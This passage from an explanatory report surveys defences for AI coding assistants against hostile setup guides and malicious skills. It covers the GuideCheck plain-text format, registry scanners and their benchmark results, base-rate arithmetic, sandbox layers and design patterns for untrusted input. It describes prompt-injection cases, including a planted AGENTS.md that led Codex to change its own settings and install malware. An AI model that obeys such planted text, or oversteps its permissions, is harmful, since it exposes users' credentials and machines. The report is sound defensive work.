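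In 105 of the 107 projects, this text was in ordinary comments. Only 0.09% of the READMEs contained the invisible characters often featured in security demonstrations, and almost all of those had innocent uses, such as emoji. A reviewer with time for only one check should therefore look for comments in the source.

The census covered popular GitHub projects, but the log viewer's guide is on the publisher's own website, where styling can also hide text. Nakibly and Babo cite a survey of the open web that found about 13 prompt injections per million pages, most of them intended to disrupt AI systems or protect the site's content. That survey searched for suspicious phrases, so it would have missed injections worded differently.

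Finding hidden text is much easier than deciding what it is for. Only about one in 25,000 of the READMEs with hidden text contained an attack. Searching for suspicious phrases doesn't help much. When Nakibly and Babo tried it on a month of GitHub issues, code proposals and comments, 116 of the 123 candidates left after basic filtering were false alarms, many of them everyday English such as "new instructions". A phrase search would probably do worse on guides, because they consist of instructions.

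The developer doesn't need to settle the question, though, because the runtime can remove hidden comments before the model reads the page. An honest setup guide rarely needs steps that only the assistant can see, so someone who only wants to install a log viewer loses very little. Removing comments does, however, disable the ones that some projects use to coordinate their own assistants. For example, one code proposal to a project related to the pandas data library contained a whole work plan labelled "invisible to human reviewers", apparently with good intentions.

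### A guide format with nowhere to hide text

In *GuideCheck*, the publisher puts the setup steps in a separate plain-text file, assistant-guide.txt, at a standard address on its website. The file has no styling or scripts that could make the displayed text differ from the source.

Guides that meet the stricter levels of the standard can use only the 95 printable ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation and the space) and line breaks. This rules out invisible characters. It also rules out letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, which an attacker could use to make a false package name appear correct.

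The file can be no larger than 8 KiB, or 8,192 characters, which is roughly 1,400 English words. snapsynapse chose the limit to suit human attention and estimates that a careful reader needs less than ten minutes. An earlier draft allowed twice as much, enough for about fifteen steps, but its reviewers concluded that people would approve that many steps without really considering them.

Commands go into "action blocks", and everything outside the blocks is only background. Each block declares a class: normal, networked, destructive, privileged, persistence-changing, data-accessing or code-executing. The riskier classes need a person's approval. Step 2 of the log viewer's guide might look like this, with an invented command and package:

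```
[action]
id: install-viewer
class: code-executing
approval: required
command: example-pkg install sample-log-viewer@2.4.1
cwd: .
notes: Gets the viewer from the public registry and installs it.
[/action]
```

(The "cwd" line gives the folder where the command runs.) The original step told the assistant to download a package. The new one commits the publisher to an exact name and version, and the developer can see both before agreeing. Step 1, which only checks the installed version, would be "normal" and need no approval.

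A guide in this format also can't include instructions to fetch and follow another guide. That rule addresses a weakness that AIR exploited in its demonstration, when it changed a linked page after reviewers had approved the skill. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traces the demonstration through its code proposal and review on GitHub. He argues that the usual scanners could not have caught it, because the text was harmless when they scanned it.

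For the log viewer, the rule affects step 5, which sends the assistant to a troubleshooting page. That page is also a guide, so the publisher would have to move the most common fixes into the main file, where they would use up some of the 8 KiB.

The standard has six levels, numbered from 0:

| Level | Requirement | What it would mean for the log viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the steps exist only in formats that can hide or change text | The guide remains a web page |
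| 1 | A plain-text guide that anyone can fetch, with a short instruction on verifying it | The publisher adds assistant-guide.txt |
| 2 | ASCII only, within the size limit, with no forbidden constructs | Invisible characters and oversized files fail the check |
| 3 | A safety contract for the assistant, required sections and approval gates | The install in step 2 waits for the developer |
| 4 | Evidence of provenance, including a hash published through an independent channel | A thief with only the website password can't make the hashes match |
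| 5 | A runtime that enforces the rules | The runtime blocks commands from outside approved action blocks |

Level 4 is the highest level a guide can reach by itself, because Level 5 is a claim about the software that carries out the guide. Neither of the project's two checkers awards Level 5. The first checker runs on the user's computer and covers Levels 1 to 3. The second is a website that also checks Level 4, but its maintainers call it a preview and say they haven't shown that it passes their own test suite, which is incomplete.

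GuideCheck had reached version 0.6.0 by June 2026. Its maintainers call it an early-stage standard and are still asking whether the file and its levels are the right approach. The project's README lists no outside adopters or independent tests. The case for GuideCheck therefore rests on its design, and nobody has yet shown that people catch more harmful steps when they review guides in this format.

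### Harm in plain view

Even if the format works as intended, it only stops attackers from hiding text in a guide, and the best-documented attacks barely relied on hidden characters or comments. ClawHavoc's false prerequisite was in the visible setup section. The cloned Paperclip skills kept their harmful setup guide in a second file, but anyone who opened that file could read it.

*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which an AGENTS.md file turned up in the Downloads folder of a customer of the security company Forever Security. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but it led Codex to change its own settings and then install a malicious package. Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of Forever Security's tests, most of which used a harmless substitute for the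 malware.

The file was 13 KB long, and the researchers think its length and dull tone helped the attack, because Codex refused a short request to install a package. The file would have exceeded GuideCheck's 8 KiB limit, but GuideCheck applies to assistant-guide.txt, not AGENTS.md. Nobody has tested whether an attacker could fit the same persuasion into 8 KiB.

Nobody reviewed the instruction file in the Downloads folder because nobody knew it was there. A website can save a file to that folder without asking, and the researchers never established how this one arrived. In TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, they advise users to look for any instruction file they didn't write, especially in Downloads or in a copied project, and "read it before you let an agent near it". They also advise against starting an assistant in the Downloads folder.

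Reading a guide helps more when the harm is in the text itself than when it is in something the text only names. Suppose the log viewer's guide included the request to upload diagnostic logs, in a properly written action block. The developer would see a step that accesses data, an outside address and a request for approval, so they would know what they were choosing even if they made the wrong choice.

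If step 2 of the guide named the wrong package, such as "sample-logs-viewer" instead of "sample-log-viewer", the block above would look just as good and still meet Level 3. The developer couldn't tell from the page which name is right or what the package does once installed.

The TrojanPony campaign relied on this second kind of harm. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that the attackers copied well-known skills and plug-ins for coding assistants and added words such as "improved" to their names. The copies did most of what users expected while installing Windows malware that could steal passwords. AIR counted 487 public repositories containing the malware on 26 November 2026. Someone could easily have read the instructions carefully and found nothing wrong, because the malware was in the accompanying program files.

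### What GuideCheck leaves out

GuideCheck's maintainers are open about these limits. Their documents repeat that "conformance is not safety", and snapsynapse decided against a green safety badge because people might come to rely on the checker instead of reading the guide. GuideCheck's *Security Policy* lists the threats the standard doesn't try to stop:

- a compromised publisher, web host, domain provider, package registry or signing key;
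- a runtime that ignores the format;
- mistakes by the human reviewer, and persuasive prose that follows all the rules;
- commands that behave differently on different machines.

These cases, together with a publisher who is hostile from the start, cover most of the attacks described so far. The first exclusion is slightly too broad, because the separate hash at Level 4 should reveal a change by a thief who controls only the web host.

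The second exclusion probably matters most at the moment. The rule that only action blocks count as instructions depends on a runtime that enforces it. Without one, a sentence in the background prose or in a block's "notes" line can still influence the assistant. The format ensures that a person can see that sentence, but it doesn't make the model ignore it.

Step 4 is also outside the standard's scope. When a reader asked whether GuideCheck covers text an attacker injects during a session, snapsynapse replied that it currently covers only setup guides. The error log can contain a visitor's false diagnosis even if the guide reaches Level 4.

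The class labels also call for some caution because the publisher chooses them, and a hostile publisher could label a dangerous command "normal". GuideCheck's checkers look for forbidden patterns and missing approvals, which should catch crude cases. But they never run the commands, so they can't detect what an unfamiliar program would do.

### The cost to authors and the limits of readers

Publishers would have to maintain a second version of each guide. If a publisher updates the web page but forgets the text file, the two will differ, and a developer who reads the page will again approve something other than what the assistant follows. Developers would have to get used to reading the text file itself. At Level 4, publishers would also have to publish a new hash elsewhere whenever the file changes.

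The limit on which characters a guide can use is much less convenient for authors who don't write in English. A French author has to leave out the accents. A Japanese author has to use English or Latin transliteration, which many of the guide's readers will find harder to check, even though the rule is meant to make guides easier to review. It might be a better compromise to let a guide declare one other script and still forbid invisible characters, though this would bring back some lookalike letters.

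The size limit would also exclude many existing guides. In the sample of popular ClawHub skills that Saha and colleagues altered, the average SKILL.md was about 2,000 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 characters, which is close to the limit before counting any other files. The presentation skill in *Skill-Inject* has about 253,000 characters, about 31 times the limit, and would take around five hours to review at snapsynapse's reading pace. Splitting such a skill into guides of the permitted size would satisfy the rule, but reviewing them all would take just as long.

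This effort seems reasonable for a widely used program with a short installation, where one afternoon's work by the publisher could save thousands of users from inspecting a web page's source. Small projects have less reason to bother, so the lack of an assistant-guide.txt is weak evidence that a publisher is dishonest. Having the file is also weak evidence of honesty, because ClawHavoc's publishers wrote hundreds of lines of documentation for each skill, and attackers like them could certainly fill in action blocks.

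Even when the format is short and honest, the reader has to understand it. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* reports that the people installing skills are often ordinary employees, not developers. Many of them want an assistant to install the skills because they don't understand the commands. None of the 15 participants in Kao and colleagues' study identified the harmful instruction as suspicious, though nobody had asked them to look for one.

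Readers would probably do better with specific questions than with a general request to check the guide. A non-expert can often tell whether a step:

- sends files or logs somewhere, and to whom;
- touches passwords or keys;
- leaves something running afterwards;
- installs anything other than the program they asked for.

GuideCheck's classes roughly match the first three questions, so an honest publisher's labels would direct the reader to the right steps. A reader who can't answer one of these questions has good reason to ask someone else before approving.

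A model can help with the rest. In Schmotz and colleagues' tests, models were much better at recognising a harmful skill when asked to assess it. A developer could therefore have a second assistant, with no access to files or the terminal, review the guide first. This review is more reliable if the guide is in plain text, because both assistants and the developer can read the same short file.

The developer may then read only the summary, which creates a new gap between what they approve and what the assistant follows. The guide's author may also be able to influence the summary, since the reviewing model reads the author's text. Nakibly and Babo guarded against this risk by instructing their classifiers never to follow the hidden text they were judging. It is safer for the reviewing model to point to particular steps, which the developer then reads in the original.

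For most people, spending ten minutes checking a plain-text guide is worthwhile when the assistant will have access to passwords or customers' data, but hard to justify for every small installation. The developer in the example would have a good chance of noticing the log upload. To catch a wrong package name, they would do better to use some of that time to find the project independently and compare its package name with the one in step 2.

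## What can registries detect and remove?

A registry can check a skill once for everyone who later installs it, which would spare each user the ten minutes of reading. Its staff can also compare uploads. Dozens of near-identical skills from one new account are suspicious even if each looks harmless. But a guide on a publisher's own website never passes through a registry. Suppose the log viewer's publisher also offers its guide as a skill, with a script that "checks the installation" by sending the diagnostic logs to the support address.

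### Four ways to screen a skill

| Method | How it works | What it could find in the log viewer's skill | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Search for text, code or file hashes typical of attacks | A network command in the script | Harm worded like an ordinary step |
| Program analysis | Traces how data moves through the code without running it | A path from a file to an outside address | Steps that are only in the instructions |
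| A model that reads the skill | Compares what the skill does with what it claims to do | An upload that a log viewer doesn't need | Varies with the model |
| Observation in a sandbox | Runs the skill with an assistant and records what happens | The upload itself | Actions that depend on conditions absent from the test |

All four methods have trouble with actions that are legitimate in one skill and malicious in another. For example, the security company Socket publishes a skill that downloads and runs outside code and contains an access token. The audit on skills.sh's *socket-scan* (2026) page lists both facts and still passes the skill, presumably because a security scanner has to download its tools and the token is a public one for demonstrations.

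*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent uses a model to make this distinction. Its scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, first searches for risky patterns to show the model where to look. The model then reads the files, without running the skill, and compares the skill's behaviour with its stated purpose. It can return "normal", "malicious" or, when it can't establish intent, "suspicious", which would probably be the right verdict on the log upload.

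### Testing scanners on verified attacks

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Only 703 of the malicious skills came from a real registry, ClawHub. These were too alike to be a good test by themselves: 86.3% relied on a fake prerequisite, as ClawHavoc did, and two accounts had published 81% of them. The researchers therefore generated another 3,214 by adding known kinds of attack to honest skills. (The remaining 27 came from the scanners' own test files.)

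Each generated skill was verified by giving an AI coding assistant a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. The assistant worked in an isolated container for up to six minutes while monitoring software recorded files, programs and network connections. A skill entered the benchmark if the run showed at least one sign of attack that the generating model had listed in advance, or if a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, was at least 70% confident that the expected behaviour had occurred. Skills that failed were rewritten up to three times.

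About 95% of the attacks in code passed, compared with 76% of the text-only attacks. Text-only attacks leave no trace in the system's records, so the researchers mainly used GPT-5.4-mini to judge the assistant's output. They also accepted runs in which the assistant recognised and refused the injection. The text-only attacks in the benchmark are therefore recognisable as attacks, but some may never have worked.

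| Scanner | Method | Caught, all 3,944 malicious skills | Caught, the 703 real ones | Flagged, 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a model | 98.4% | 92–96% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | Rules and a model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | A model | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
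| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

(The range for Sentry is a calculation from the paper's breakdown by type of harm.)

The scanners that used a model caught far more of the full set, but they also flagged between a sixth and a third of the harmless skills. The strongest scanner, Sentry's full mode, caught 97.6% of the text-only attacks, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that it collapses on prompt injection. Its main weakness is false alarms. The abstract's description fits AI-Infra-Guard better, because that scanner caught 99% of the attacks that involved code but 74.8% of the text-only ones, and only 35.8% of the skills that put biased or false content into the assistant's answers. That last category is the closest to a guide that steers its user to a product.

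VirusTotal did much better on the real skills because 609 of the 703 delivered malware, and it caught 99.3% of those. It caught only 3 of the 33 classed as credential theft. Its measured false-positive rate probably understates the true rate, because Guo and colleagues took their harmless skills from the most downloaded ones that had passed ClawHub's screening. That screening uses VirusTotal, so skills that VirusTotal had flagged were less likely to be in the sample.

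Scanner makers publish better figures than those in the table. Snyk reports that its most severe category of alarm caught 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the top 100 legitimate skills on skills.sh. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the table, since it covers only one severity level and a small sample. Zero false alarms among 100 skills is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

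Tencent's researchers ran AI-Infra-Guard with nine different models on their own benchmark. With each model, it caught about 95% or more of the malicious skills, but the false-positive rate ranged from 1.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.7% with GPT 5.5. Switching models could therefore change a registry's number of false alarms by a large factor, even if its rules stay the same. The published false-positive rates are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests that the test included only 166 harmless skills and that 1.2% means two false alarms.

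### Analysing instructions and code together

The log viewer's script might upload whatever file it receives, while SKILL.md tells the assistant to give it the logs. Someone who examined either part alone would see only half of what happens. *From Instructions to Exploits* describes a system, SCS, that connects the two in four steps:

1. A model translates the instructions in SKILL.md into simple statements, such as "read this file" or "send this data to that address". Explanations and formatting advice produce no statement.
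2. Program analysis extracts the corresponding operations from the scripts.
3. The system joins both sets in one graph that shows how data passes between them.
4. Fixed rules follow each piece of data through the graph, recording how trustworthy its source is, how private it is and what the skill can do with it. They flag dangerous combinations.

The model translates instructions but doesn't decide whether the skill is malicious, so verdicts should depend less on which model is used. Each model tested translated 92.5–94.5% of 400 test instructions correctly.

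SCS was tested with five models on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. On average, it caught 95.2% of the malicious skills, and 80.2% of the skills it flagged were malicious. These figures imply that it also flagged about 24% of the harmless skills. The 80.2% figure looks high mainly because half the skills in the test were malicious.

SCS's precision was much lower on a real registry. It flagged 2,473 of 66,157 ClawHub skills collected in April 2026. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious, about 25% of those flagged. One publisher had uploaded 354 of the malicious skills, the same number as ClawHavoc's busiest account, so many of them probably came from that already known campaign.

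If the other 1,846 flagged skills were harmless, the false-positive rate on the registry was about 2.8%, far below the 24% on the benchmark. The benchmark may have been unusually hard because its harmless half included some of ClawHub's most-installed skills, which probably do more than the average skill. A false-positive rate measured on a small balanced benchmark is a poor predictor of how many skills will be flagged in a registry.

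### Screening when a skill is loaded

A registry's scan can't detect changes made to a skill after review. SkillGate, a system from Yang and colleagues, runs on the user's computer and screens skill text when the user installs it or a server delivers it during a session.

SkillGate first compares a skill's text with 530 patterns. If nothing matches, as with 67% of the test files, the skill passes without further checks. Otherwise, a model receives only the passages around the matches, up to 8,000 characters in total, and classifies the skill as safe, suspicious or malicious. SkillGate then allows the skill, warns the user, quarantines the skill or blocks it, depending on the verdict and the model's confidence.

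Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 real harmless skills and 150 malicious ones written by hand.

| Version | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 90.0% | 27.1% |
| A model that reads every file in full | 80.4% | 1.8% |
| SkillGate (patterns, then a model) | 76.9% | 1.1% |

The combined version sent the model 77% less text than full reading and took about 0.8 seconds per file on average, short enough that few users would object. However, the model never receives the 10% of malicious skills that match no pattern, and it wrongly clears some of the malicious skills it does receive.

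These rates are less certain than they look. In three runs on the same 1,500 harmless skills, SkillGate raised 7, 24 and 20 false alarms, possibly because the provider updated the model between runs. The malicious examples were artificial, and the test assumed attackers who don't know about SkillGate. That assumption may not last, because SkillGate's code and patterns are public.

### Why most alarms can be false

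Malicious skills are rare, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. The survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 gives a realistic starting point. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detector catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

*malicious skills flagged = 157 × 0.95 ≈ 149*

*harmless skills flagged = 98,223 × 0.02 ≈ 1,964*

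*share of alarms that are right = 149 ÷ (149 + 1,964) ≈ 7%*

The next table repeats the calculation with measured rates. For VirusTotal, it uses the detection rate on real skills.

| Detector | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (95%, 2%) | 149 | 1,964 | 7% |
| SkillGate (76.9%, 1.13%) | 121 | 1,110 | 10% |
| Sentry, full mode (98.4%, 23.4%) | 154 | about 23,000 | 0.7% |
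| VirusTotal (87.9%, 0.1%) | 138 | 98 | 58% |

If a registry automatically blocked every skill the illustrative detector flagged, it would block 13 harmless skills for every malicious one. Automatic blocking is easier to justify for a detector with very few false alarms, such as one that recognises known malware, but honest publishers still need a way to appeal. Sentry's full mode would be unusable for blocking, although it caught the largest share of malicious skills in the benchmark.

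The noisier detectors are better used to select skills for human review. At an assumed 15 minutes per skill, one person would need about 13 weeks to review the illustrative detector's 2,100 alarms, compared with about 12 years for the whole collection. Guo and colleagues report that daily submissions on the major platforms rose to more than 500. That volume is manageable at a 2% false-positive rate, which would produce about ten false alarms a day and take two and a half hours to review. Sentry's rate would produce about 117 false alarms a day and 29 hours of work. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 13 out of 14 alarms may also start to clear them without checking properly.

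The same detector's alarms are much more likely to be right during a large campaign. When Koi audited ClawHub, 341 of its 2,857 skills were malicious, so at the illustrative rates 87% of alarms would have been right. A registry that notices a burst of similar uploads could reasonably block more readily for a while.

A registry could also require two detectors to agree. If the second had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, 78% of their joint alarms would be correct. But combinations did poorly in Guo and colleagues' tests, which added two general-purpose tools, a software package scanner and a prompt-injection detector, to either Sentry or AI-Infra-Guard. Requiring all three tools to agree cut false positives to 1.2–1.6% but caught only about 36% of the malicious skills. The added tools missed too many because each examines only code or only text.

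### One layer of several

Trail of Bits got harmful skills past the scanners used by ClawHub and skills.sh, and concluded that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious content in skills. OpenClaw has since used one of those skills as an example in the instructions for its *ClawScan* (2026), a tool that runs several scanners and passes their results to a judge.

Scanner makers generally present their products as parts of a larger defence. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes VirusTotal as especially useful for known malicious files but says it does not replace ClawHub's own analysis. Tencent's researchers call different detection techniques complementary. On this view, screening removes crude attacks with little effort and leaves the rest to other controls. VirusTotal's results on the real skills support the claim about crude attacks, which have been the most common kind so far.

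Scanning is worth doing if it stops most of the copied malicious skills in another campaign like ClawHavoc, but a pass is weak evidence that a skill is safe if its publisher tried to avoid detection. The danger is that users treat a pass as a recommendation. OpenClaw's *API and trust* page advises, "Install only content you understand and trust", which is hard for non-experts to follow.

### What ClawHub and skills.sh do now

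ClawHub is open to any publisher and audits each release. According to OpenClaw, the audit covers the instructions, files and declared permissions, along with findings from VirusTotal, AI-Infra-Guard and Nvidia's SkillSpector scanner. It checks especially for mismatches between what a skill declares and what it does. Users may see a release marked as clean, suspicious, malicious or awaiting checks.

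OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that signed-in users can also report skills. For severe problems, staff can place a publisher or a listing under a "moderation hold". ClawHub's *Safety and Operations* says this may hide existing content from public discovery or keep the publisher's later uploads hidden until staff review the issue. However, ClawHub does not repair other people's skills. A user who finds an unintentional flaw in one has to report it to the publisher, so a vulnerable skill may stay available for as long as the publisher ignores the report.

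The security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk audit the skills on skills.sh. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* says that the site hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results and leaderboard. Anyone with a direct link can still reach them but sees a warning before installation. The installation program also displays the audit results. SkillSafe, a vendor, reports that the site's API can return results from two more companies, Runlayer and ZeroLeaks. Runlayer analyses behaviour while a skill runs, according to linuxctrl's *Security & Trust Scoring*, which documents another company's tool.

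An audit can also warn about what it could not check. In skills.sh's *Security Audit — snyk — vp-skills* (2026), Snyk rates a skill as medium risk because, while running, it fetches other skills whose text could then control the assistant. The warning is useful even if everything the skill fetches today is harmless. These audits had been running for months when the cloned Paperclip skills reached the site's trending list in July 2026.

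### Verified publishers and curated collections

Registries can also verify that a skill publisher's account belongs to the company or project it names, which would make impersonation harder. ClawHub has a partial version of this check. OpenClaw lets the owner of a brand or project name submit proof to staff, who can then reserve, transfer or hide the disputed name. But the real owner has to notice the problem first.

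Like a signature, verification says nothing about what the skill does, and it doesn't help if a thief is using the publisher's account.

Unlike a typical registry, a curated collection makes a skill available only after someone approves it. Trail of Bits recommends that organisations maintain such collections for their employees, fix each skill to a specific version and control who can add or update skills. It also publishes its own collection. Anthropic lets organisations manage the plugins available to their staff, and SkillSafe says skills.sh has a curated set of skills, each from the company whose product it covers.

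The base-rate problem largely disappears in a small collection. Reviewing 200 skills at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, so the curators can read every skill instead of relying on a scanner to choose which ones to read. They also have to review each update. A small collection offers less choice, so a developer who needs an obscure log viewer may not find it there and will go back to the open registry. That limitation seems acceptable for an employer whose assistants can reach customers' data. Individual users rarely have anyone to curate for them, though they could use a collection published by a company they trust.

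### What removal leaves behind

Removing malicious skills from a registry works well against new installations. By 15 July 2026, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills in *From Instructions to Exploits* were still identifiable on ClawHub, 19 labelled malicious and four suspicious. All those from the two publishers responsible for 88% of the cases were gone.

But installing a skill copies its files to the user's computer, so removing the skill from the registry doesn't delete that copy, and the assistant will continue to load it. The measures that ClawHub and skills.sh describe apply to listings, new uploads and new installations. A developer who installed the log viewer's skill on Monday could still be using it months after the registry removed it on Thursday.

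Deleting the local copy may not be enough either. One real skill in *MalSkillBench* changed the assistant's settings so that every new session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

Complete removal also takes away users' means of finding out what they installed. Someone who looks up a deleted skill may find no entry and assume its author withdrew it. Guo and colleagues had to reconstruct some removed skills from the version history of the skills' repositories. A registry could instead block installation but keep a public entry with the skill's name and publisher, the hashes of the bad versions, and the reason for removal.

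Runtimes could then compare installed skills with those entries at startup and warn the user of any match. Some of the data already exists, because skills.sh can supply a hash of a skill's contents, according to SkillSafe. The check would miss modified copies, and the warning would come after the skill had run, perhaps many times. But the warning would at least reach people who don't read security news, probably including most of those who installed a malicious skill by mistake.

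## What can the assistant's runtime prevent?

Registries can't keep every hostile guide away from users, but the runtime can stop a harmful step after the model has decided to carry it out. Rescorla recommends planning for cases where the model makes that decision.

### Giving the assistant less to lose

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. For the log viewer, that is access to the log folder, the viewer's settings and one registry, but not to the SSH keys or cloud credentials in the developer's account.

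*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an assistant never have more access than its user, and preferably much less. It also recommends replacing some ordinary terminal commands with narrower ones. For example, a standard file-search command can also run a program on every file it finds, so the assistant would get a tool that only searches.

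If a task does need a credential, a short-lived one limits how long a thief can use it, but an automated attack can use it within seconds. The credential's permissions therefore matter more than its lifetime. The Amazon Q attacker relied on a token with overly broad permissions, and a shorter lifetime might not have helped.

A hardware security key keeps the secret on a separate device, so nobody can copy it from the laptop. The setup Apache Magpie recommends includes a key that signs only after the developer touches it, a physical step that text in a guide cannot perform. However, Magpie advises against requiring a touch for SSH logins, so a program on the laptop might still log in to other machines while the key is plugged in.

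### Apache Magpie's four layers

Magpie's maintainers handle reports of unpublished vulnerabilities, so their assistants regularly read text from strangers next to confidential material. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes how they limit the damage. The main version is for Claude Code and has four layers:

- **Clean environment.** A wrapper starts the assistant without the environment variables that hold passwords and access keys.
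- **Sandbox.** Terminal commands can read the project folder and a short list of exceptions, but not the rest of the home folder. They can connect only to listed addresses.
- **Tool permissions.** Rules forbid the assistant's own tools from opening certain folders, and forbid certain commands.
- **Forced confirmation.** The developer has to approve actions that other people can see, such as pushing code.

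On Linux, the sandbox shows each command only the permitted folders, so the cloud credentials file does not appear to exist. On a Mac, the operating system blocks attempts to read the file. On both systems, connections go through a local proxy that checks the requested host name against the list.

The sandbox covers terminal commands but not the assistant's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which run with the developer's full access. Only the permission rules stop those tools from opening the SSH keys. A developer who turned on only the sandbox would probably not realise that the tools could still open the keys.

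The rules that forbid particular commands are much weaker. Magpie calls them "advisory" because there are many ways to start a program that a text pattern doesn't match. The network list is the real control on exfiltration because it applies no matter which program makes the connection.

### Uploading a credentials file

Suppose a hostile version of the log viewer's guide has a step that uploads the developer's cloud credentials file to the support address, and the model follows that step. The file is in its usual place in the home folder, and the assistant could read it with a terminal command or its own reading tool.

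| Layer | With a terminal command | With the assistant's reading tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clean environment | No effect, because the credentials are in a file | No effect |
| Sandbox, files | Stops the step, because the command can't find the file | No effect, because the tool runs outside the sandbox |
| Tool permissions | Might have stopped it, if a rule matched the command | Stops the step, because a rule forbids that folder |
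| Sandbox, network | Would have blocked an upload to an unlisted address | Would have blocked an upload from the terminal |
| Forced confirmation | Would have applied only to a listed action, such as pushing code | The same |

The upload therefore succeeds only if the file protection and the network list both fail. The file protection fails if the developer keeps a copy of the credentials in the project folder, because the assistant can read it there by either route. The contents then enter the context window, and if another company hosts the model, that company receives them too. The network list can fail because it includes GitHub and other general services that accept uploads. An attacker could use one of these as the destination, much as the researchers did in the Context7 demonstration. Forced confirmation would then be the only layer left, and Magpie warns that a determined attacker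 may avoid triggering it.

Apache Magpie therefore overstates the protection when it says on its installation page that a protected session "cannot exfiltrate via `curl`", a common download and upload program. Elsewhere on the page, it says more accurately that the setup reduces the risk to the project folder.

The assistant has to read the diagnostic logs to do its job, so, as with the misplaced copy, only the network list and the developer's approval can keep them on the machine.

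### Approval gates and tired reviewers

An approval gate makes the assistant stop until a person agrees. Endor Labs, a security company, says that most of the agents in its Agent Kit can only read. The two that can change things need a separate approval for each kind of change, including editing files, pushing a branch and opening a code proposal, so agreeing to an edit doesn't authorise the agent to publish it.

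In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose three tiers of approval. Read-only actions on non-sensitive data need no approval. Changes within the user's own environment need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data. Anything irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as the credentials upload, needs approval with more than one form of identification. The tiers seem sensible, but Tallam and Miller don't report testing them with users.

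They and others worry about approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they agree without reading. The evidence is mostly indirect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research on mental fatigue and on privacy notifications in apps, and Tallam and Miller cite a 2016 study of "security fatigue". *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. These sources make fatigue very plausible, but they don't establish how many requests from an assistant a developer can handle before it sets in.

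*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, and found that a person came between the model's output and the resulting action in only 2.78% of them. People often build such automation to run unattended, so the share may well be higher for coding assistants.

A sandbox reduces fatigue because the runtime no longer has to ask about commands that can do little harm inside it. For the log viewer, the developer might then have to decide only on the package, the background service and anything that leaves the machine. If a guide follows GuideCheck's format, the runtime could use the guide's action classes to help choose which steps to ask about, but it should treat them only as hints because the publisher writes them.

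The runtime should also write the approval request itself, using the file and destination in the tool call. Otherwise, a deceived model can give the user a false reason to agree, as happened with the fake maintainer's comment.

Some harm can bypass the runtime's checks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant could add a malicious package's name to the developer's code without installing anything. When the code fails to run, the developer may install the package themselves.

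### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Sandboxes and approvals limit what the assistant can do after hostile text has influenced it. Another approach is to design the assistant so that such text can't determine its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an assistant has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

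| Pattern | How it works | What it could do for the log viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Offer a ready-made "install the viewer" action, with no diagnosis of faults |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Prevent the error log from adding a step, though not from changing the details of one |
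| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Classify log entries one at a time, so that a hostile entry can't affect the others |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Let the planner handle a package name without seeing the page it came from |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and the isolated model | Do the same with a more complicated plan |
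| Context minimisation | The runtime deletes text once it has served its purpose | Remove a pasted guide after the assistant has extracted what it needs |

The paper's closest case to the log viewer is a coding assistant that reads online documentation and installs packages. In the safest design it considers, an isolated model converts the documentation into a strict format, such as one that limits method names to 30 characters, and the coding assistant sees only the result. A long instruction to copy the SSH keys would probably not fit this format, but a wrong package name easily would. The assistant would also lose the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

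Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, is simpler. It allows an unsupervised assistant at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If the assistant needs all three, its actions should require a person's approval or another reliable check.

For the log viewer, following an outsider's guide makes the first property unavoidable, and an installation always changes something, so the assistant must give up access to private data. The rule is a useful quick test, but two properties are enough for some kinds of harm. An assistant that can't see any private data can still install malware that may find some later.

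### How CaMeL works

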